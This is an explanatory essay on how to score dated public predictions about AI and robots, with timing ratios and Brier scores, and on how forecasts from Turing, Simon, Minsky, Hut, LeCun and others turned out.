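# The Track Record of Informal Public Predictions About Robots and AI

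## What counts as a prediction, and how can it be scored?

Since the 1950s, people have publicly predicted what computers and robots will do, and many have attached a date. Researchers made these predictions in newspapers and futurists made them in books. Company leaders now make them in interviews and at conferences. Members of the public have also made predictions in opinion polls, on online forums and by betting money. Some of these predictions were right, some were wrong by decades, and many were too vague to judge.

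Most of this forecasting was informal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, notes that past forecasters of AI mostly had fuzzy targets and that nobody tracked the results systematically. Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments are more formal. Surveys ask AI researchers for a probability or a year; in a 2023 survey, the median answer gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Tournaments collect probabilities on precisely worded questions, and over time their organisers can identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on world events. The researchers are not trained forecasters and the superforecasters are not AI specialists, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for giving one kind of expertise more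 weight than the other. Scoring predictions is the only way to find out how far lay forecasters, who have neither kind of expertise, fall behind these two groups.

### From a vague claim to a scorable one

A dated prediction is a statement that something will or will not happen by a stated time. Resolving it means deciding, once that time has come, whether it came true. This requires a date, an observable event, and a person or source responsible for the decision.

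Many old forecasts about robots give a date but don't define the outcome clearly enough to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found many of them too imprecise to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as "many" and how widely people would have to use them. He also asks whether a machine would count as "high-IQ" if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess.

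Suppose someone rewrites the second half of the sentence as "By 31 December 2000 a computer will have beaten the reigning world chess champion in a match under tournament conditions, according to the official result." Anyone can check that forecast, and it came true, because IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. An equally fair rewrite is "By 31 December 2000 a computer will have scored above 130 on a full adult IQ test, spoken questions included, with a psychologist giving the test." That forecast failed, because no machine of 2000 came near such a score. Whether the 1964 forecast was right depends on which rewrite one picks, so whoever rewrites a vague forecast after the event has a large influence on whether it is judged correct.

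Ambiguous wording also causes problems for forecasters. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether a 2026 contest question about an "ai created song" covered a human composition with an AI voice, or a song with a few generated loops in the background. The commenter's estimate ranged from 80% down to 5% depending on the answer.

Some vague predictions can still be judged. Muehlhauser accepts a verdict when all reasonable readings lead to the same one. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do, and by 1985 that was false on any reasonable reading of "any work". Precision does not guarantee a verdict, however. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the people who tried to check it had to guess because their sources had no figures for 2000 itself.

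Vagueness has not gone out of fashion either. In December 2024 the National Law Review published 65 expert predictions about AI and law for the coming year. A Mexican university laboratory split them into 141 separate claims and checked each by hand, and LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* reports that many were almost impossible to get wrong. The laboratory now puts five yes-or-no questions to a forecast:

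- Does it resolve to a plain yes or no?
- Does it name who will act?
- Does it name a date?
- Could a public source confirm it?
- Would an informed person be in real doubt about it?

"By December 2026, at least 5 federal courts will use generative AI" adds a date and a threshold to the vaguer "AI will be adopted in courts." The prediction that law firms will go on investing in technology fails on the last question, because it is very probably true and nobody deserves credit for making it. LabDerIA also borrows a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. If a real clairvoyant would have to ask what a prediction meant before saying whether it will come true, it needs clearer wording.

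### Scoring dates

For a forecast that names a year, a simple measure is the timing ratio:

timing ratio = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

Suppose that in 2000 Anna predicts that shops will sell a shirt-ironing robot in 2010, Ben predicts 2050, and the robot goes on sale in 2025. Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait gives Anna a ratio of 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 and Ben a ratio of 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. Anna did better in years, missing by 15 to Ben's 25, but Ben did slightly better by ratio, since he was out by a factor of 2 and she by a factor of 2.5. The ratio seems the fairer measure when forecasts look different distances ahead, because a five-year error matters much less in a fifty-year forecast than in a one-year forecast.

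Suppose that at the end of 2026 no shop sells such a robot. Anna's ratio then has no final value, only a lower bound of about 2.6 that rises every year. Ben's is at least 0.52, so his forecast could still prove too early, too late or exactly right. Dropping these open cases and averaging the rest makes optimists look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out forecasts about machines that never arrived, which were the most premature.

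Wording also affects the score. "In 2010" is a best guess, whereas "by 2010" is a deadline, so an event that happens before the deadline makes the forecast true, whatever the ratio. A plain count of hits and misses, on the other hand, treats a near miss and a fantasy alike. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The report marked this prediction a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, which makes the timing ratio roughly 4. The prediction had the direction right but was much too early for a one-year forecast.

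### Scoring probabilities

Other forecasters give a probability. The Brier score is the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Because the error is squared, confident mistakes raise the score disproportionately. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so someone who professes to know nothing and answers 50% to every question averages 0.25.

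Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to stop forecasters from announcing probabilities they did not believe because the scoring rule rewarded it. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says so, 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 if she rounds up to certainty, and 0.25 if she says 50%. In general, someone who believes in a probability q and announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

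Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2, and readers have to halve his scores to compare them with modern ones. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* puts the combined forecasts of users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, at 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. That is better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but still far from a perfect score of 0.

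Comparing Brier scores between people who answered different questions is risky. Muehlhauser points out that forecasters of sport or weather may score better than forecasters of rare disasters only because their subjects are easier to predict. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill, tries to correct for this by adjusting its scores for difficulty, according to the research group Epoch AI.

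The bigger obstacle to scoring informal predictions is that hardly anybody gave a probability. "Likely" and "possibly" mean very different things to different people, and "it will happen" may or may not mean 100%. Bets help a little, because the odds imply a minimum probability that the backer assigned to the event, but that minimum can be low. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 only needs to think the event is more than 20% likely, so they may win money on something they did not expect to happen.

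### Capability, deployment and things that will not happen

Many disputes over old predictions come from confusing capability, which is what a machine can do in a test or demonstration, with deployment, which is its regular use in the world. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both forecasts could come true, even though they seem to conflict.

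The lag between capability and deployment varies widely. American manufacturing as a whole took two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity to show productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Experts seem to expect a long lag for AI. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as one about economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the 69-year gap may come from wording, though, since they also report that rephrasing a question within a single definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

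Predictions that something will not happen need separate handling. "Robots will cut hair in ordinary salons by 2030" can come true on any day before the deadline but can fail only when the deadline passes. The reverse is true of a no-earlier-than prediction, such as "Robots will not cut hair in ordinary salons before 2030." If one scores such forecasts in 2026 by counting only those already settled, every optimistic forecast will be correct and every sceptical one wrong, because the opposite outcomes can't be settled until 2030. A prediction that something will never happen is even harder to score, because events can refute it but no date can confirm it.

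When a no-earlier-than prediction fails, the timing ratio is only an upper limit, because the speaker may have expected a much longer wait. If someone said in 2015 "not before 2040" and the event came in 2025, the ratio is at most 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. Over short periods, though, sceptical predictions are easier to get right, because most specific events do not happen in any given year. The State of AI Report remarks that a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without providing any useful information.

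### How a score can mislead

Selection effects are the most damaging problem, because a collector who keeps only the memorable, failed or successful predictions has determined the result before scoring anything. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website by Patrick Grady, lists 37 records. Grady says he aims neither to ridicule nor to vindicate, and the collection is a useful source of dated quotations. But under its *Methodology & scope* rules, a record closes only when the date has passed and events have falsified the prediction, or when the predictor has retracted it. The rules provide no way to close a record as correct, so the list cannot yield a hit rate or show that AI forecasters are always wrong. Collections of uncannily accurate forecasts have the opposite bias. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on either side, rest on hand-picked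 examples.

A collector who keeps the hits as well as the misses can still have too few cases. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven forecasts by 4 September 2026, with one hit and four misses. Each of the five came from a different person, so every forecaster with a result has a record of either 0% or 100%, which is too little to rank them on. The overall success rate of 20% is little more reliable. The five are not a random sample of AI forecasts, because the site selects what it calls the "loudest" predictions. Even if they were, one hit in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to about 70%.

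When a prediction is loosely worded, a grader can invent what the speaker left out. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". Grady's archive lists this as wrong, with a deadline of 2021, though Ng named no year. The archive also lists a 2016 remark by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, that "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years was to beat human-level vision, hearing, language and general cognition. A goal is weaker than a prediction, since people sensibly aim for things they doubt they will achieve.

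Some forecasters grade their own work, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does with his yearly scorecard. Even honest self-grading can be generous. The State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict and tells readers to be suspicious of its "partials", forecasts it counts as half right. That suspicion is justified because the success rate depends on how partials are counted. As of July 2026, the report had graded 59 forecasts as 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. Its success rate was 53% if partials count for nothing, 59% if they count for half, and 66% if they count in full, and its site has displayed all three figures. In the next round, five of the ten verdicts were partials. The gap can be far wider when the grader is looser. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, but when the blogger Dan Luu checked the list of predictions cited for that figure, he got 7%.

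Finally, a grader may reinterpret the criteria once the outcome is known. Metaculus recommends fixing the scoring method before collecting data, because afterwards one can usually find a method that favours the preferred result. Informal predictions are mostly graded too late to follow this advice. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger opened its entry on this prediction in June 2026 and grades it on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Checks by two language models supported the verdict.

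The number of employed radiologists is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but it cannot resolve the dated part of his statement, which was a claim about capability. To score that claim, one would need to test the systems of 2021 on a fair sample of radiologists' daily work and agree on how much of it a machine must do better than they do.

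## How did the early promises of thinking machines turn out?

Between 1950 and 1988, several famous scientists made dated predictions about thinking machines, which people still quote to show that AI researchers are bad at timing. Nearly all were too early, many by a factor of 1.5 to 4. But some have since come true, some were vaguer than they sound when quoted, and a journalist may have invented the most notorious one.

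### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool at least three interrogators in ten. Interrogators who guessed at random would be wrong half the time.

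No machine had done this by 2000. The first claim to attract much attention came in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had fooled 10 of 30 judges. That is 33%, just over the 30% threshold, but with so few judges the true rate could be from about 17% to 53%. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance.

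A much better test came eleven years later. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds. The interrogator in each round chatted with a human and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, and then chose the one that seemed human. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. These are the shares of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

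| System | Students | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's threshold was fooling interrogators 30% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored well above that when the researchers told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who writes in slang, and interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa exceeded 30% with online workers and fell just short with students. The paper reporting these tests sets a stricter standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance.

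ELIZA's 23% probably doesn't mean that Turing's bar was almost within reach in the 1960s, when this rule-based chatbot was built. Many of the people who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, and an interrogator in 1970 or 2000 had no polite chatbots to compare it with.

Jones and Bergen had earlier run an easier version, in which the interrogator talks to only one witness. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, and in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) it did so in 54%, while actual humans did so in 67%. The test is harder for a machine to pass when the interrogator compares it directly with a person, and interrogators in other three-way tests identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Turing's prediction therefore came true between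 2023 and 2025, which makes the timing ratio about 1.5. If the 2014 result counts, the ratio is 1.3.

Turing also put the necessary storage at about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Home computers had that much by 2000, but it doesn't seem to have been nearly enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, and at 16 binary digits each they take up about 6,500 times the storage he estimated.

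He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction has no clear test, but the evidence suggests he was wrong. Minsky (1982) began *Why People Think Computers Can't* by remarking that most people think computers will never be able to think. Jones and Bergen cite a count showing that the debate about the Turing test had produced more than 800 separate claims and counterclaims by 2009.

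### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell allowed much less time. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh, which the two men published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
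- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

None of the four had clearly happened by November 1967. The theorem prediction is still hard to date because nobody said how important the theorem had to be. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, which gives a ratio of 3.9. But the conjecture is hardly famous, and the program did not come up with it. A stricter judge might not count the prediction as fulfilled until the AI proofs of famous problems in 2026, which would make the ratio 6.9.

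Simon's prediction that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in music written by a computer is hard to score because it may have been close to true when he made it. He mentioned in the same speech that the ILLIAC computer in Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the result "aesthetically interesting". But the prediction called for more than one critic and for stronger praise than "interesting". In the 1990s, some listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's composing program for real Bach. If those pieces count, the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 4, but critics disagreed about their merit.

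The psychology prediction failed. Psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing, but most of their theories are still not programs. Conversable Economist quotes this prediction only up to "qualitative statements", and that shortened version would be almost impossible to get wrong. In the published speech, the statements must be about the characteristics of computer programs.

### Chess, where both sides made predictions

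Chess mattered to early AI researchers because many of them thought it would lead to everything else. They believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence, according to a history of the period quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) earlier study of old AI forecasts.

Strong chess players were less impressed. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one who had read about the program behind Simon's forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The player was right to doubt Simon's ten-year forecast, although he told the story long afterwards and dated the speech to 1956.

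The best-known doubter was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In his 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he attacked the field's optimism and pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, an MIT program, to the delight of AI researchers. His defeat showed how fast programs were improving at the lower levels of play. Simon's forecast still failed, because when it expired that same year the best program played like an ordinary club member.

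Dreyfus's predictions are harder to score than either side tends to admit, because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant that it was impossible with the programming methods of the time. His claims held up much better as criticisms of those methods than as claims about digital computers in general. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report but concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

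In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined the bet, and the stakes grew to £1,250. In August 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, then the strongest program, lost one game, won the match and collected his winnings. He said afterwards that the program was much stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. A later program, Deep Thought, beat him by four games to nil in 1989. That was 21 years after the bet, or 2.1 times the ten years his opponents had predicted.

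In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a chess program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence. He thought it might refuse a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Simon had predicted it would take ten years; it took thirty-nine and a half, a ratio of 4.0. On a strict reading, Simon's exception for the rules applied all along, because only humans compete for the official title and no computer has ever held it.

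Simon and Hofstadter both seem to have assumed that champion chess required something close to human thought. Simon believed researchers were about to understand human thought, so the date he predicted was too early. Hofstadter believed they were far from understanding it, so he expected the champion program to have many other abilities. A huge amount of calculation turned out to be enough. The sceptics were right about the date but did not foresee how a machine would win. People later had much the same argument about Go.

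### The perceptron in the newspapers

On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference about the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), The New York Times reported the next day, on page 25, that the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

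This promise had no deadline, so it has no timing ratio. Machines now talk, see and write, and some walk. None can build a copy of itself unaided, and no accepted test exists for whether a machine is conscious. The dated promise was far more modest. Digital Computer Newsletter (1958), a Navy publication, said the first purpose-built perceptron was about a year from completion. Rosenblatt had run experiments on it by March 1961, so the timing ratio is at most 2.7. The machine could tell squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy.

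Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, blamed the press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He insisted that the perceptron was a model of the brain and that inventing artificial intelligence was not his main purpose. But the newspapers don't deserve all the blame. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt in 1958 as saying that it "would be possible" to build brains that were conscious of their existence. Saying that something is possible is weaker than forecasting it, but the claim invited the headline. The Navy's own notice announced that Rosenblatt had proved the concept of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training, when he had only a simulation on an IBM computer.

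### Machines as clever as people

The remaining promises concern general intelligence. Simon's prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. He also thinks people exaggerate the prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face.

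This defence only partly works. Comparative advantage determines who does which job most economically, so humans could keep some jobs even if machines were better at all of them. Simon was cautious about deployment, but he made a bold claim about capability, and it is still false in December 2026 because no machine can do the full range of physical work that people do.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Nobody has built one yet. Good was unusual in stating something like a probability, and since it was above 50%, his Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Muehlhauser found that Good's estimate moved sixteen years later between 1962, when he guessed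 1978, and 1970, when he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years.

Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and he missed it. Whether the prediction has come true since is open to argument. Minsky added that few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and one could reasonably say that the AI systems of 2026 have achieved this. The ratio of actual to predicted time would then be between 2.0 and 2.4.

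Three years later, Darrach (1970) attributed a much more extreme prediction to Minsky in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine. Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal.

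There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described following the robot down a corridor, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers. On the other hand, Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016. Minsky later said that his real view had been McCarthy's joke that intelligent machines would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest evidence of his endorsing it dates from 1981. The quotation failed as a forecast, and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists it under Minsky's name, but it shouldn't count against his record.

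The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the measured growth of computing power to the point where it would match his estimate for the human brain. The archive quotes him as being "confident" in 1988 that this growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to the archive, the hardware trend held but the abilities failed to appear. Whether language models have since achieved them depends on how much "humanlike" includes. If the models of 2023 were good enough, the abilities took about 35 years to arrive instead of the predicted 22, a ratio of 1.6.

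| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Average interrogator at most 70% right after five minutes | about 2000 | True by 2023–2025; some say 2014 | 1.5 (or 1.3) |
| Turing, 1950 | Talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" | about 2000 | Disputed, probably not yet | at least 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | True in 1997 in all but title | 4.0 |
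| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | True, but date disputed | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Music of "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Disputed | about 4, if Cope's program counts |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories will be programs or statements about them | 1967 | Not yet | at least 6.9 |
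| New York Times, 1958 | Machine will "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious | none | Partly true; consciousness disputed | none |
| Simon, 1960 (reissued 1965) | Machines capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 (1985) | Not yet | at least 3.3 (3.1) |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | Not yet | at least 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | 1992–1997 | Disputed | at least 2.0 to 2.4 |
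| Minsky according to Darrach, 1970 | "General intelligence of an average human being" | 1973–1978 | Not yet; authorship disputed | at least 7 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers with "humanlike abilities" | about 2010 | Disputed | at least 1.6 |

The shortest deadlines tend to have the worst ratios, but this is weak evidence about who understood AI best. Most of these events took at least forty years or have still not happened, so anyone who predicted ten years was bound to be off by a factor of four or more.

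### Were these promises typical?

The optimists included leaders of the field such as Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy. According to Moravec, McCarthy started his Stanford laboratory in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, an aim Moravec considered plausible for its time. But Muehlhauser concludes that only some of the earliest researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades, and that most early publications gave no timeline.

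Many equally eminent people disagreed. At a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered one of Minsky's hopeful bets by asking whether he would live long enough to see it settled. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected few spectacular results from simulated nerve networks "within the next decade or two", unless brain science had a breakthrough. That prediction held up, though people rarely quote it.

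Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked a larger group of experts about the future in a RAND study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The respondents sat on six panels, one on automation, and each panel answered four rounds of questions about two months apart. Between rounds, the organisers sent everyone a summary of the answers and asked dissenters for their reasons. This procedure, the Delphi method, spares people having to contradict a colleague in public or defend an opinion they have already announced.

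The vague, hard-to-score forecast of "high-IQ machines" by 2000 comes from this study. Its other automation forecasts are almost as hard to score for timing. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a look back at the study for RAND, Bauman (2020) counted automated language translation as a success but gave no predicted date for it. She did give a date for population, which the 1960s experts put much too late. They expected the world to reach eight billion people by 2100, and it did so in 2022, a ratio of 0.43.

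The best evidence on what AI researchers as a group believed comes from a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, in more than 50 years, or after 2022. The field had already had several disappointments by 1972, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960.

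The famous quotations therefore seem to represent a prominent minority, and people still repeat them partly because they turned out to be wrong. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined date from before 1971. Just three date from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, although companies were investing heavily in AI for much of that time. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, and older researchers were warning their colleagues not to promise too much again.

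## How did claims that machines could not do something turn out?

A claim that a machine cannot do something is also a forecast, and it can be as wrong as a promise that the machine will succeed, even though sceptics tend to sound more careful. To score such a claim, a reader needs to know its scope and, if it has one, its date. The scope is harder to determine, because later sceptics, like Dreyfus on chess, have often left it unclear whether they meant one system, one method or every possible machine.

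### A hundred years for Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* explained why Go would be much harder for computers. A player has about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and about 200 in Go, so four moves can lead to roughly 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half per move to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue did in chess. It would still have struggled to tell which position was best, because Go has no simple equivalent of counting the pieces. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the newspaper that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and that it might take even longer.

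A computer beat a top Go player less than nineteen years after Hut's prediction. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced a Go program built at Google DeepMind, and that March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Hut's timing ratio is at most 0.19, because he said the wait could be longer than his estimate. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*. Using that match as a stricter test would raise the upper limit only to 0.20.

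Hut was not a computer scientist, but the journalist who had quoted him called his estimate the prevailing wisdom in an article that the Deccan Herald carried after the Lee match. Programmers understood the obstacle. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of 1997, called brute-force search worthless for Go and said that a program would have to "play smart like a person". He had given his own program some 1,100 patterns to recognise. AlphaGo did search, but it picked out promising moves with neural networks trained on human games and on games against themselves. The denial was therefore correct about Deep Blue's method, but it was a mistake to assume that nobody would find a better one for a century.

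By 2014 the estimates were shorter. For the Wired article *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win*, Levinovitz (2014) asked the programmer Rémi Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said he didn't like making predictions but guessed ten years, and it took two. He was off by eight years and Hut by 81, but both overestimated the wait by a factor of about five. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had given a similar estimate to Coulom's in 2007, and AlphaGo arrived about a year before Hsu's ten years were up.

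### Questions that stumped language models

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in Technology Review that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, "has no idea what it's talking about". They had run 157 short tests of common sense. In one, GPT-3 had to continue a story in which someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. It succeeded on 71 tests, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis wrote the tests to be hard and left out any that a program based on GPT-3 had already answered sensibly, and they did not claim that the tests were a fair sample.

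In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *My Bet* that a newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered four of six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020. He also tried similar examples of his own, in case OpenAI had added the published ones by hand. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They reran 80 examples and found a 50% success rate, up from 45% in 2020. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in the rerun it answered five.

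The objection was sound, and with 80 tests a gain of five percentage points could easily be chance. But it was little help in predicting what later models could do. Current models routinely answer questions of this kind. That doesn't refute Marcus and Davis's verdict on GPT-3, which failed nearly half of their tests, but it shows how quickly a verdict on one system can become outdated.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in a January 2022 interview that a machine trained on text would never know that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, however powerful the machine became. He believed that no text explains this because everybody finds it obvious. About a year later, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which handled the example easily. Current models do too, but they also learn from images, so they are weaker evidence about what text can teach.

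LeCun used the example in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning* to argue that people and animals learn how the world works mostly by watching it. He said a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because she already knows what happens to a car that goes over a cliff, while the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his later estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, with the optic nerve carrying about a megabyte a second, has taken in nearly 10¹⁴ bytes. By his calculation, a person would need 400,000 years to read that much text. LeCun concluded that human-level intelligence from text alone is "never going to happen".

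LeCun has kept to this view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Meta AI, Open Source, Limits of LLMs, AGI*, he said that models like GPT-4, which produce text one piece at a time, would not lead to superhuman intelligence, and Brown University (2026) reported that he was still calling for a new approach. His view may never get a clear test, because developers no longer train their leading models on text alone. Even if one of these models reached human level next year, he could say that something other than text had made the difference.

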